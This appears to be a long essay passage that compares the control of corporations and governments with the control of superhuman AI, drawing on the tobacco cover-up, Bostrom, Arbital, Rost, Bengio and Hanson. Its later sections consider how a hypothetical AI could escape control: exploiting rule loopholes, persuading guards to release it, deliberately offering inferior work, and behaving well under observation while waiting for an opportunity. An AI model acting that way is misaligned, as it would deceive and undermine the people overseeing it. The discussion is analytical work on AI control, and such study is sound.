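Unlike the East India Company, which conquered openly, cigarette makers did much of their harm by hiding what they knew. In 1950, researchers in Britain and the United States published large studies linking smoking to lung cancer. In 1953, Claude Teague, a chemist at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the evidence for the company and found that it tended to confirm the link.

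In December 1953 the heads of the leading American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a joint response to evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. The next month they placed an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers that denied there was any proof that smoking causes the disease and promised to pay for research.

In 1964 the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health officer, announced that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Tobacco companies kept concealing their own knowledge long after that, especially what they knew about addiction. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, had written in a memo that nicotine was addictive and that selling it was the company's business. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told a congressional committee under oath that they did not believe nicotine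 was addictive.

That defence failed within a few years, after internal papers leaked and many state governments sued. One of the lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of pages of documents. In November 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, to accept limits on their advertising, and to close the research council and the lobbying institute through which they had spread doubt. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had broken racketeering law by deceiving the public for half a century. Congress gave the FDA power to regulate tobacco in 2009.

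About 44 years passed between the newspaper advertisement and the settlement. At a return of 7 per cent a year, a company can cover a dollar of penalty due in 44 years by setting aside about five cents today. The two largest cigarette makers also raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack when the states signed, so smokers paid much of the settlement. The companies stayed in business, and the deception had almost certainly been profitable. In 2014 the Surgeon General attributed more than 20 million American deaths since 1964 to smoking. Many of those people would have smoked whatever the companies admitted, but even a small share of 20 million would be a very large number of deaths.

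### Why societies survived these errors

One way to read this history is that governments and courts did bring corporations under control, though late. The East India Company lost its army and its territory, and the cigarette makers lost in court. Britain and the United States survived both episodes and made better rules afterwards. This is close to LeCun's view that people make a technology safe by correcting its faults as they appear, and it gives some support to Premise 1. Legislators did learn from disasters. The thalidomide disaster, for example, led Congress in 1962 to require drug makers to prove that their products were effective as well as safe.

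But LeCun described corrections that people make while the harm is still small. Parliament passed the Regulating Act only after a famine had killed at least a million people, and the states settled with the cigarette makers only after millions of smokers had died. Those deaths could not be undone, though society could still act against the offenders afterwards.

On the other reading, control worked only because no corporation could first destroy the state's ability to control it. The East India Company had a larger army than Britain's, but it still depended on Parliament to renew its charter, on the Royal Navy to protect its ships and on the government to lend it money. No cigarette maker could have closed the courts. The deterrence condition has the same weakness, because a fine doesn't deter an offender that can stop anyone from collecting it.

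Ng relied on a similar distinction when he discussed the pause. He approved of the strict containment rules that biologists adopted for some genetic research after a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, because even the most powerful governments cannot switch off an escaped pathogen. He thought AI was different because governments can have servers shut down. His optimism therefore depends on the harm remaining reversible, and he would presumably want stricter rules for any AI system that its operators could not shut down.

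Grace's objection also relied on the historical record, but that record is compatible with a high risk. Suppose the chance of some corporation doing irreversible harm to the whole of humanity had been 0.75 per cent every year since 1600. The probability of four centuries without such an event would then be about 5 per cent, so the record does not rule out that rate. Yet at the same rate, the chance of at least one such event in the next century would be about 53 per cent. The true rate is probably far lower, and for most of those years no company could have done such harm. But the evidence for a lower rate comes from what people know about the limits of corporate power, and counting the years without a catastrophe adds little to it.

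Fossil fuels fit the optimistic reading less well than tobacco does. Scientists at the oil company Exxon forecast global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s onwards, while its executives publicly stressed uncertainty in the science. Much of the carbon dioxide emitted in that period will stay in the air for centuries, whatever courts decide. Those emissions required a whole industry, its customers and permissive governments, so no single corporation did irreversible harm on its own. Still, controls that respond only to visible damage work poorly when the damage appears decades after its cause.

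Premise 1 is therefore true only in a modest sense. Societies have controlled corporations well enough to survive their worst conduct, though they have often failed to prevent it. That record is reassuring about AI only if there is reason to expect that people will still be able to act after a serious mistake.

### Governments as the fairer comparison

Some critics of the analogy object that corporations are the wrong organisations to study. If the greatest danger comes from the most powerful AI systems, the proper comparison is with the most powerful human organisations, which are governments. Corporations may seem controllable mainly because governments restrain them. No state lets a company own nuclear weapons, for example, and some companies might well have acquired them if allowed. The East India Company, which had a state's powers, behaved much like a conquering state.

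Governments have a far more alarming record than corporations. China's rulers caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961. By the mid-1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads between them. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to judge whether the report was true, and he correctly decided that it was a false alarm.

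Most of the methods that work for controlling companies have no counterpart for a powerful state. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States owed Nicaragua compensation for supporting armed rebels and laying mines in its harbours. The United States refused to pay and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Its expected penalty under the judgment was close to zero because no higher authority could make it pay.

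Governments face other kinds of control. Voters can dismiss them, their own courts can overrule them, and rival states can threaten them. Democratic governments are also supposed to serve the people they rule, whereas a company's directors answer mainly to its shareholders. So a government may be harder to compel than a corporation but better aligned with the public. However, elections and constitutions took centuries to develop, and they have often failed when the people with the weapons chose to ignore them.

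LeCun named governments alongside corporations when he argued that law keeps superhuman entities in line, so the record of governments also counts against his argument. Premise 1 mentions only corporations and does not depend on how well anyone controls a state. But applying it to AI is difficult, because societies control a company largely through a state that has more force than the company and can take away its permission to operate. An AI system that still needed that permission would be in much the same position as a company. One with more power than any state would be more like the United States in 1986, when a court ruled against it and nobody could enforce the judgment.

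## What kind of intelligence a corporation has

Corporations, like the governments that restrain them, rely mostly on human thinking. According to Premise 2, a superhuman AI's intelligence would differ from a corporation's in kind, not only in amount. Whether that is true depends partly on the nature of corporate intelligence, which is very uneven. Companies far surpass any individual at some tasks but do no better than one talented employee at others.

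### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three ways in which an intellect could greatly exceed a human one. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, describes them as follows:

- **Speed superintelligence** does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller intellects that work together. It is especially good at parallelisable tasks, which people can split into parts and do at the same time. It improves by gaining members or by organising them better.
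- **Quality superintelligence** can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice. It need not be faster or better at the things humans can already do. Bostrom compared the gap to the one between humans and other animals.

Corporations come closest to collective superintelligence, but they lack speed and quality superintelligence. AISafety.info illustrates the lack of quality with an example from physics. Albert Einstein invented general relativity, but ten thousand average physicists working together probably would not have.

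Even as collectives, corporations fall short of Bostrom's standard for superintelligence. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* cites his book for a definition that requires a system to vastly outperform "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. No existing company can do that, because existing companies are among the systems it would have to outperform. The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research uses "superintelligence" more loosely. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he thinks it has existed for thousands of years and should be understood as a collective system. He and Bostrom could agree on everything a corporation can do and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent.

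Bostrom also argued that each form could eventually produce the other two. For example, a company that cannot think better than its staff might still build a machine that can. The three forms therefore differ in what they can do directly but can all eventually bring about the same things, which makes it hard to treat them as permanently separate classes.

### Designing aircraft and playing Go

Arbital argues that corporations far outperform their best individual members at some tasks but not at others. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had taken up the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little more than find its strongest player. It would probably have played only slightly above that person's level and lost to the world champion.

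Engineers can design an airliner's wings, engines, wiring and thousands of smaller parts separately, as long as they agree on how the parts fit together. But a good move in Go depends on the whole board, so ten players cannot find one by each thinking about a tenth of it.

When people can work on parts of a task in parallel, output grows roughly with the number of people, minus what they lose to coordination. When one person has to understand the whole task, a group does about as well as its best member, so adding people helps only by raising the chance that one of them is exceptional.

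Suppose ability at some task follows a normal distribution and a company hires at random. The table shows how much the expected ability of its best employee rises as the company grows. The last column gives that ability in standard deviations above the average person.

| Employees | Output on parallelisable work | Expected ability of the best employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.5 |
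| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 4.4 |

For large groups, the figure in the last column grows roughly in line with √(2 ln *n*), where *n* is the number of employees. On an IQ-like scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best of 1,000 people would score about 149 and the best of 100,000 about 166. Hiring a hundred times as many people therefore multiplies the company's output on parallelisable work by a hundred but raises its best employee's score by only 17 points. If the company hired all eight billion people on Earth, its best employee would score about 196, or 6.4 standard deviations above average.

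The company also has to find its best employee. If its test has a correlation of 0.5 with real ability, the top scorer's expected ability is half the figure in the table. The top scorer among 1,000 employees would be about 1.6 standard deviations above average, and the top scorer among 100,000 about 2.2.

Companies do not hire at random, and a small laboratory may employ a genius when a supermarket chain with a million staff has none, which confirms that size is a poor way to get exceptional thinking. The most gifted people may also stand out more than the bell curve implies. But however ability is distributed, no company can hire anyone better than the best person alive, and a superhuman AI is by definition better than that person at nearly every cognitive task.

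Experiments on small groups fit this picture only roughly. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* surveys several. In 1924 Gordon found that averaging people's guesses of an object's weight gave more accurate answers than individuals did, and that averaging over larger groups was more accurate still. In 1952 Taylor and Faust found that pairs and groups of four beat individuals at a game like Twenty Questions, but that groups of four did no better than pairs. In 1938 Thorndike found that groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. People solving a crossword can divide up the clues, but making one requires fitting all the words together.

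Shaw's 1932 study found that groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did. This could happen even if no group outperformed its best member. If a lone person solves a problem 20 per cent of the time, at least one of four people working separately will solve it 59 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). But Shaw also found that members caught one another's mistakes, which could lift a group above its best member. In a 2010 study by Woolley and colleagues, a group's results depended more on how well its members coordinated than on how clever its cleverest member was. The best-member rule is therefore an approximation, and a well-organised group can outperform its best member.

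Science may follow the same rule on a much larger scale. A reader of *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances in four published lists and wrote that the number per scientist fell by a factor of at least a thousand between 1800 and 2000. He blamed poor organisation, since scientists cannot read most of what their colleagues publish. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Both explanations fit the counts, so the decline does not show how much a better-organised collective could achieve.

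### Crowds against chess champions

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated chess player, played one game over the internet against a World Team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, and they chose each of the team's moves by vote. Four young players whom Microsoft had recruited recommended moves, which team members debated on a public forum. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

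The details of the game are more favourable to the crowd than Arbital suggests when it cites the game as evidence that large groups gain little at such tasks. Kasparov wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game. One of the four advisers, 15-year-old Irina Krush, found a new tenth move that made the outcome much less certain. She then kept a running record of everyone's analysis so that people didn't repeat each other's work, and much stronger players began sending her their ideas. The World Team followed her advice on every move from the tenth to the fiftieth.

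Later computer analysis showed that the position was still a draw at that point. The team lost the draw on its 54th move, which Krush had recommended. The team still probably came much closer to a draw than she would have alone. But its helpers included Russian grandmasters, and many members used chess software, so we can't tell from the game how much the crowd itself contributed. Kasparov also had an advantage, because he was reading the team's forum, as he later admitted.

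Another crowd did better in 2025. TarjeiJS reported in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the world's top-ranked player drew with a crowd advised by five coaches, in a chess variant that shuffles the starting positions. On the fifth move, 35 per cent of voters chose a move that would have given away a piece, and a sound move beat it by only 700 votes. Paul notes in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player* that the former champion Viswanathan Anand had beaten a crowd of about 70,000 the year before. The two games had different opponents, so they do not show that doubling the crowd made the difference. Still, both crowds played at roughly the level of very strong humans, whereas an ordinary chess program today can beat any human.

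Arbital argues that corporate strategy resembles Go more than aircraft design. On this view, companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee and often worse than their chief executive. Arbital gives no measurements, and the World Team shows that good organisation can help with strategy too. But the claim matters for control, because a company trying to outwit its regulators needs good plans more than large output.

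### Mistakes that outsiders can predict

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* offers another reason to deny that corporations are superintelligent. Outsiders can often predict their mistakes. An agent is efficient relative to an observer if it makes no error of belief or strategy that the observer could predict.

Epistemic efficiency concerns beliefs. Suppose a construction company's bridges always cost about 20 per cent more than it forecasts. Anyone who knows this can improve on its forecasts by adding 20 per cent, so the company is not epistemically efficient relative to that person. It could be wrong every time and still be efficient if its forecasts were too high as often as too low and nobody could tell in advance which way to correct them. Prices of heavily traded shares are close to efficient. They are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict large changes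 in them over the next month.

An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if its strategy always serves its own goals at least as well as the best alternative the observer can think of. A modern chess program is instrumentally efficient relative to a casual player. When it makes a move that looks foolish, the player should conclude that the move is better than it looks. According to Arbital, no known agent had this property relative to all humans outside very limited domains.

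Corporations have neither kind of efficiency. In August 2013 Microsoft's shares rose about 7 per cent on the day its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, announced that he would retire. Many investors evidently thought the company would do better under someone else. Investors who spot an overpriced share can profit by selling it, which corrects the price. They usually can't profit in this way from spotting a poor chief executive, so that kind of mistake can last for years. Few companies even run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time. Arbital suggests the results tend to embarrass overconfident managers.

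A commenter on Arbital's page replied that efficiency would be enough to produce many of the effects people worry about, but that very few arguments about superintelligence depend on it. People usually worry about systems that are smarter than humans in some ways, and the commenter saw no sudden change in the safety problem when a system becomes smarter in every way. The commenter also thought that people reason better about AI by picturing an idealised corporation than an idealised human, though neither picture is very good. Many solutions to AI alignment would probably also apply to organisations, and a really good method for aligning organisations would be worth studying for AI.

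According to the answer on the same page, enough cognitive power would very plausibly make an AI efficient, and efficiency separates important superintelligences from "much weaker objects like corporations". Efficiency also provides a quick reply to people who expect a very capable AI to overlook a strategy they can see. But the answer includes the caveat that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs.

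The commenter has the better case about control. An AI system that could break into any computer and talk most people into helping it would be very hard to control, even if it always underestimated how long its projects would take. A reply to a comment on AI Impacts' article also pointed out that efficiency depends on the observer. A company may be efficient relative to a new inspector but not to a veteran who knows its habits. So corporations' inefficiency does not set them apart from every dangerous AI, though it does mean that regulators can often count on a company to make mistakes they recognise.

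Another commenter on Arbital's page tried to prove that a superintelligence would be efficient at every task. The commenter assumed that it corrects any bias it knows about and predicts its own errors better than humans can. If a human could predict one of its errors, the superintelligence could too, and would already have corrected it. The reasoning is valid, but the second assumption is nearly the conclusion itself. It may be false for a system that surpasses people at nearly all tasks but judges its own work poorly.

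### Companies that include their software

Arbital's Go example is set in 2010, and six years later a company did beat one of the world's best players. Google's subsidiary DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that defeated Lee Sedol four games to one, though nobody at DeepMind could have beaten him unaided. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised commentators, and one thought at first that it was a mistake, but it turned out to be very strong. If an employee had suggested it to a committee of professional players, they would probably have rejected it. A company that relies on human judgement can act only on ideas that its decision-makers recognise as good, or that it can afford to test.

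*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* had already argued that an organisation includes its computers as well as its people. In an intelligence explosion, an intelligent system improves itself, uses its greater intelligence to improve itself further, and so on. The post argued that organisations are already trying to do this by hiring analysts, buying computing power and paying for AI research, all of which can make them better at reaching their goals.

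The post quotes an objection from the AI risk researcher Luke Muehlhauser. He said that no organisation is better than people at everything people do, such as composing music, and that the brains of an organisation's members have to fit inside skulls, while an AI could be as big as a warehouse. The post answers that composing is irrelevant to an oil company's intelligence because it has nothing to do with the company's goals, and that many organisations already use warehouses full of computers.

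Arbital is more sceptical about corporate self-improvement. Most of a company's basic processes happen in its employees' brains, which it cannot redesign, and attempts to make the whole company think better tend to leave it with too many rules. A reader of the post also objected that organisations get diminishing returns as they grow. Another replied that diminishing returns only mean that each addition helps less than the last, and that humanity made its greatest advances during centuries of diminishing returns.

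Arbital's objection is strong where people do a company's thinking, but it weakens as the company moves more of that thinking to software, which it can improve directly. For example, a company cannot rewrite its chief engineer's mind, but it can rewrite the program that checks her designs.

This also shows that Premise 2 is ambiguous. If a company's software counts as part of the company, a superhuman AI that runs on its developer's computers is part of a corporation, and the premise compares the AI with something that contains it. The comparison makes sense only if "corporation" means people with ordinary tools. Even then, companies have been changing which tools count as ordinary for decades.

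### A difference in kind or in degree

Two intelligences differ only in degree if the weaker one could catch up by adding more of what it already has. A corporation can add staff, money and time. If no realistic amount of these would let it do a task that an AI can do, that is a good reason to say the two differ in kind, at least for that task.

Mathematics is a useful place to look for such a difference because people have worked on its famous problems for decades and computers can check the answers. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the proof innovative and the first historically significant one by an AI model. But human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks, which suggests that the model's work was within their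 abilities even though the model got there first.

The evidence from October is harder to interpret. OpenAI released results on 372 problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture is roughly that, for some problems about satisfying many constraints at once, even a poor approximate solution is extremely hard to find. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She wrote that the AI's proof depended on a completely new construction, which she called "alien craziness". Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, had certified the result, but Aaronson wrote that apparently no human had understood more than a few of the proofs, if any.

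Other details suggest a difference of degree. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone result once rumours of the AI's proof had spread. Moshkovitz still thought there might be a proof based on a more natural construction, and she thought people had a lot to learn from the strange one. Aaronson pointed out that many of his colleagues had been closing in on one of the other results, about the limits of a type of quantum circuit.

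In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a computer-checked proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, produced with Anthropic's models. The hypothesis concerns functions closely connected to the prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Someone who read one line every five seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 12 years to read it all. A company could split the reading among 100 people and finish in six weeks, but each of them would have read only a hundredth of the proof.

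So people can divide up the reading of a proof much more easily than the work of understanding it as a whole. But a long proof isn't necessarily deep, because formal code spells out many steps that mathematicians normally skip. People may still find a short explanation of the central idea. If they do, the gap between them and the models will look like a difference in time and effort.

The Unique Games proof also shows how uneven a system's abilities can be. The model solved a problem that experts had failed to solve, but many graduate students could have explained the solution more clearly. Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI, and she complained that its citations were often irrelevant.

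Intelligence is hard to rank on a single scale running from animals through humans and corporations to superhuman AI, because which entity is better depends on the task. A corporation is far better than an individual at designing aircraft but about equal at Go. OpenAI's model was better than the experts at finding proofs but worse at explaining what it had found, so neither ranks above the other overall.

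Premise 2 is therefore not true of every possible superhuman AI. Corporations already surpass the most capable human at work they can divide, so an AI can be superhuman without surpassing a corporation. A single copy of an AI only slightly better than Boeing's best engineer would probably design a worse airliner than Boeing does. Such an AI would have different strengths from a corporation but would not be a higher class of intelligence.

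The premise is much more plausible for systems far beyond the human range. Arbital points out that an AI could enlarge a single mind, whereas a company has to hire more people, who must explain things to each other in words. An AI could also add copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, and improve its basic algorithms. A system that did all this would have both the large output of a corporation and better thinking than any employee, a combination no corporation has had.

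A superhuman AI is not safe merely because a series of small improvements could produce it. Inferring that it is safe would be what Arbital calls the continuum fallacy, the error of treating two things as the same because no sharp line divides them. A large enough difference of degree might matter as much as a difference in kind. How hard the system is to control depends on which abilities show the largest gap, since a system far better than everyone at proving theorems is much less worrying than one equally far ahead at deceiving its supervisors.

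## Whether a more intelligent entity escapes control

According to Premise 3, a superhuman AI's intelligence would let it escape the controls that work on corporations. But AI systems are also fast, easy to copy and hard to monitor, so if people lost control of one, its intelligence might not be the reason. A thought experiment can separate the effect of intelligence from the effects of these other traits.

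A hypothetical drug company uses an AI system to propose new medicines. The system thinks far better than any person, but no faster, and only one copy exists. Staff record everything it reads, writes and does, including its working notes. They have time to read it all, though they cannot always understand it. Nobody knows whether the system has aims of its own. If intelligence alone is enough to escape control, the company and its regulators should lose control of the system despite these limits.

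### Governing what nobody can follow

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost argued that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. To test this, he imagined a superintelligent AI with limited public authority, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty. He set six requirements for such an arrangement and illustrated each with a human institution or an existing tool.

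| Requirement | What people must be able to do | Existing case |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Follow and accept the reasons for decisions | Judges in Wisconsin may consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, though its maker keeps its workings secret |
| Accountability | See what the authority does, make it explain itself and penalise failure | Central banks publish minutes and testify to legislators, and politicians choose their leaders |
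| Corrigibility | Correct the authority or shut it down | Cincinnatus, whom Rome made dictator in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within 16 days and resigned |
| Non-domination | Contest decisions, so that nobody has unchecked power over them | Member states, the European Parliament and the courts can challenge the European Commission |
| Subsidiarity | Confine the authority to problems that lower levels of government cannot handle | In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected to a draft EU law on collective action, and the Commission withdrew it |
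| Resilience | Carry on if the authority fails | After the financial crisis of 2008, governments added new layers of supervision |

None of these cases is a complete success. The Commission, for example, said it withdrew the draft law because governments did not support it, not because it accepted the parliaments' objections. But Rost thinks such checks work tolerably well because overseers can still judge for themselves. Legislators can see whether a central bank has met its inflation target. If its explanations are obscure, they can question its governor or appoint a different one.

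Rost argued that these checks would stop being independent with a far more capable AI. Following the AI's reasons, judging its performance and contesting its decisions all require the ability to evaluate it, which people would lack. Three independent checks that each miss one bad decision in five would together miss only one in 125, but if they all depend on a single ability, they may all miss the same one in five.

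Better tools for inspecting the slow genius would not necessarily help, because people could not follow its reasoning even if they saw all of it. Rost distinguishes this problem from that of reasoning people cannot see. COMPAS has only the visibility problem, which its maker could solve by publishing the program.

However, the argument supports Premise 3 less than it seems to. Rost defines a "radical" gap in ability as one wide enough to weaken the checks that work on existing institutions, so it still has to be shown that a particular AI would be that far ahead. He was also writing about an AI that governs people. He thinks failures of legitimacy and non-domination call for new political theory, but these mostly concern the AI's right to rule. Failures of accountability and corrigibility are closer to control, and he thinks technical progress might fix them, though he has some doubt about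 accountability.

People can also judge results without understanding how anyone achieved them. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without knowing exactly how it works, because trials show that it does. Regulators could test the slow genius's medicines in the same way. Rost accepts that people might judge an authority by its record, but warns that a very capable agent could anticipate and shape the measures they use. The slow genius might design a drug that passes a three-year trial and causes cancer 20 years later. Drug companies once caused such delayed harm by accident with diethylstilbestrol, a hormone for pregnant women that gave some of their daughters cancer many years later.

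### Loopholes and the number of rounds

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio noted that legislators keep patching laws as corporations find loopholes. He doubts that people would get many chances to fix the rules for a superintelligent AI, which would be smarter than the best legal team.

Bengio describes an AI that has a main goal *G* and must also satisfy *S*, an approximate description of what is unsafe, probably written in ordinary language. If the AI can easily achieve *G* without violating *S* under any interpretation, there is no problem. Otherwise, it has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it is likely to find an interpretation of *S* that fits the wording but defeats its purpose. Suppose the drug company asks the slow genius for a powerful painkiller on which no patient becomes dependent during the trial. If a harmless painkiller is too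 hard to find, a drug that causes dependence only after the trial would also meet the request.

Agreements between people have the same weakness. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) points out that contracts usually, and maybe necessarily, fail to specify the intended behaviour in every situation. Courts fill some of the gaps by asking what the parties meant, and some laws forbid abuses that nobody has foreseen. Since 2013, for example, British tax authorities have been able to cancel the benefits of an abusive scheme even if it complies with the letter of the law. But someone still has to understand a scheme well enough to recognise it as abusive, which may be difficult when the slow genius devised it.

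How many loopholes people get the chance to close depends on how much harm each one does first. If each has a probability *q* of causing a disaster society cannot recover from, the chance of surviving *n* loopholes is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 0.1 per cent, society has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a hundred loopholes. If *q* is 5 per cent, its chance falls below half after 14.

A cleverer opponent would probably find more loopholes and worse ones, raising both *n* and *q*. But *q* also depends on what the opponent can do with a loophole. Hardly any loophole would be fatal to society if the slow genius could only propose medicines, which regulators can take off the market, but a single loophole might be fatal if it ran a laboratory that modified viruses. Legislators would also have about as much time between rounds as they have with companies, because the slow genius works at human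 speed. Bengio's argument is therefore much stronger for a clever system with dangerous equipment than for clever systems in general.

### Persuading the controllers

The slow genius might not need a loophole if it could persuade its controllers to give it what it wanted. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive current AI models are in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

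In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about a nonpolitical topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The best performers could win up to £1,000.

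| Persuader | Average shift towards the position, in points, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Members of the public who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but the coaching did not significantly improve their results. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to an AI model increased donations by an average of 21 pence per person, and talking to a professional canvasser by 7 pence.

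In one test, which resembles the slow genius, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI models write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters, sending roughly 55 words per message after a minute and a half. Normally the models wrote 294 words in less than a second. Under these limits they were no more persuasive than the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The average number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

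These results suggest that the AI models won by supplying more material, not by understanding people better. A company can also hire champion debaters, so an AI that only matches them is no more persuasive than a corporation can be. But these models were not far better than people at thinking. The slow genius might choose its 55 words much more skilfully, and it could talk to the same controllers every day for years.

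The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. That is reassuring about political opinions, but less so about a guard who could do something irreversible in one moment of weakness. In 2002 Yudkowsky tested this informally by playing a confined AI in text conversations with two people who had been sure they would never release one, and both let him out. He never published the conversations and lost some later rounds, but the test suggests that a persuader may not need superhuman intelligence.

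How the company divides authority among its staff may matter more than how persuasive the AI is. Suppose the slow genius has a 10 per cent chance of persuading any given employee to break the rules, and that employees decide independently. If each of 20 employees can release it alone, the chance that at least one will do so is 88 per cent. If release requires three particular employees to agree, the chance is 0.1 per cent. The slow genius would try to make their decisions less independent, for example by giving all three the same convincing reason, but full records would let others see the attempt.

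### Experts who work for people less expert than themselves

Patients hire surgeons and investors hire fund managers to do work they could not do themselves. Economists study these arrangements as relationships in which a principal delegates a task to an agent, who often knows more. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls principal-agent theory and the law of agency "robust analytic frameworks" for many of the problems AI agents raise.

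The economist Robin Hanson was more optimistic in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who feared that AI systems pursuing easily measured goals would gradually leave people unable to influence society's course. Hanson wrote that economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, unreliable information about results and coordination among agents, but have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Economists' models typically assume that agents reason perfectly, and the agents still gain only modestly at the principal's expense.

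A simple model shows why. A company pays an agent *w* if a project succeeds and nothing if it fails. Doing the work properly costs the agent *c*. The project succeeds with probability *p* if the agent does the work and *r* if not. The agent gains from working only if

(*p* − *r*) × *w* ≥ *c*,

so the company must offer at least *c*/(*p* − *r*). On average, an agent who accepts that offer and does the work gets *r* × *c*/(*p* − *r*) more than the work costs. Economists call this extra gain an agency rent. If the work costs $10,000 and raises the chance of success from 40 to 80 per cent, the company must offer $25,000 for success, and the rent is $10,000. If the project would succeed only 20 per cent of the time without the work, the rent falls to about $3,300, because success is then better evidence that the agent did the work.

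The formula does not include the agent's intelligence. If the company could see whether the agent was working, it could pay $10,000 for the work itself, and the rent would disappear. Staff can see everything the slow genius does, but they cannot tell whether it is doing its best. It could offer a mediocre painkiller when it knew how to make a better one, and staff might not recognise the better one even if its chemical formula were in the genius's notes.

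Like almost all principal-agent models, the model also assumes that the company knows everything the agent could do. Such models therefore leave out the case that worries people most, in which the agent thinks of a harmful action that never occurred to the principal. They usually assume that courts will enforce any contract, and hardly any of them include a principal who reasons less well than the agent. Small changes in the assumptions can also completely change their results. An agency rent measures only what the principal loses on the task, not what the agent later does with its gains. This research therefore doesn't show that very intelligent agents are safe.

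Hanson thinks the burden of argument lies with anyone who says AI is radically different from the agents economists have studied. That seems fair as a reply to people who say a more intelligent AI must escape control, but it is less persuasive as a reason to expect that such an AI won't escape.

He suspected that a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to manage the kingdom would do better with more capable agents. History includes some counterexamples. Edward V of England was twelve in 1483 when his uncle and official protector took the throne as Richard III, and Edward was probably murdered. In 1629 the chief minister of the Siamese kingdom of Ayutthaya deposed its ten-year-old king after about five weeks. But ministers and generals have also deposed many adult rulers, so these cases do not show that the gap in understanding was to blame. Richard also had soldiers and allies, unlike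 the slow genius.

The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra used a similar example to reach the opposite conclusion. In a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, she imagined an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no adult allies. He has to choose someone to run it, but dishonest applicants can seem as reasonable in an interview as honest ones. Her example is more about trust than supervision. It fits the slow genius well, because an AI that shares its controllers' aims and one that is waiting for an opportunity would both be expected to behave well under observation. But waiting helps the second AI only if its controllers eventually give it an opportunity.

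### Intelligence and power

Arguments that a more intelligent entity will escape control often assume that it can overpower its controllers because it thinks better than they do. Grace doubts this because money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and she knows of no reason why a lead in intelligence should eventually outweigh them all. She roughly estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Elected politicians are only somewhat cleverer than the people they represent, and the high-IQ society Mensa is not a major force in the world.

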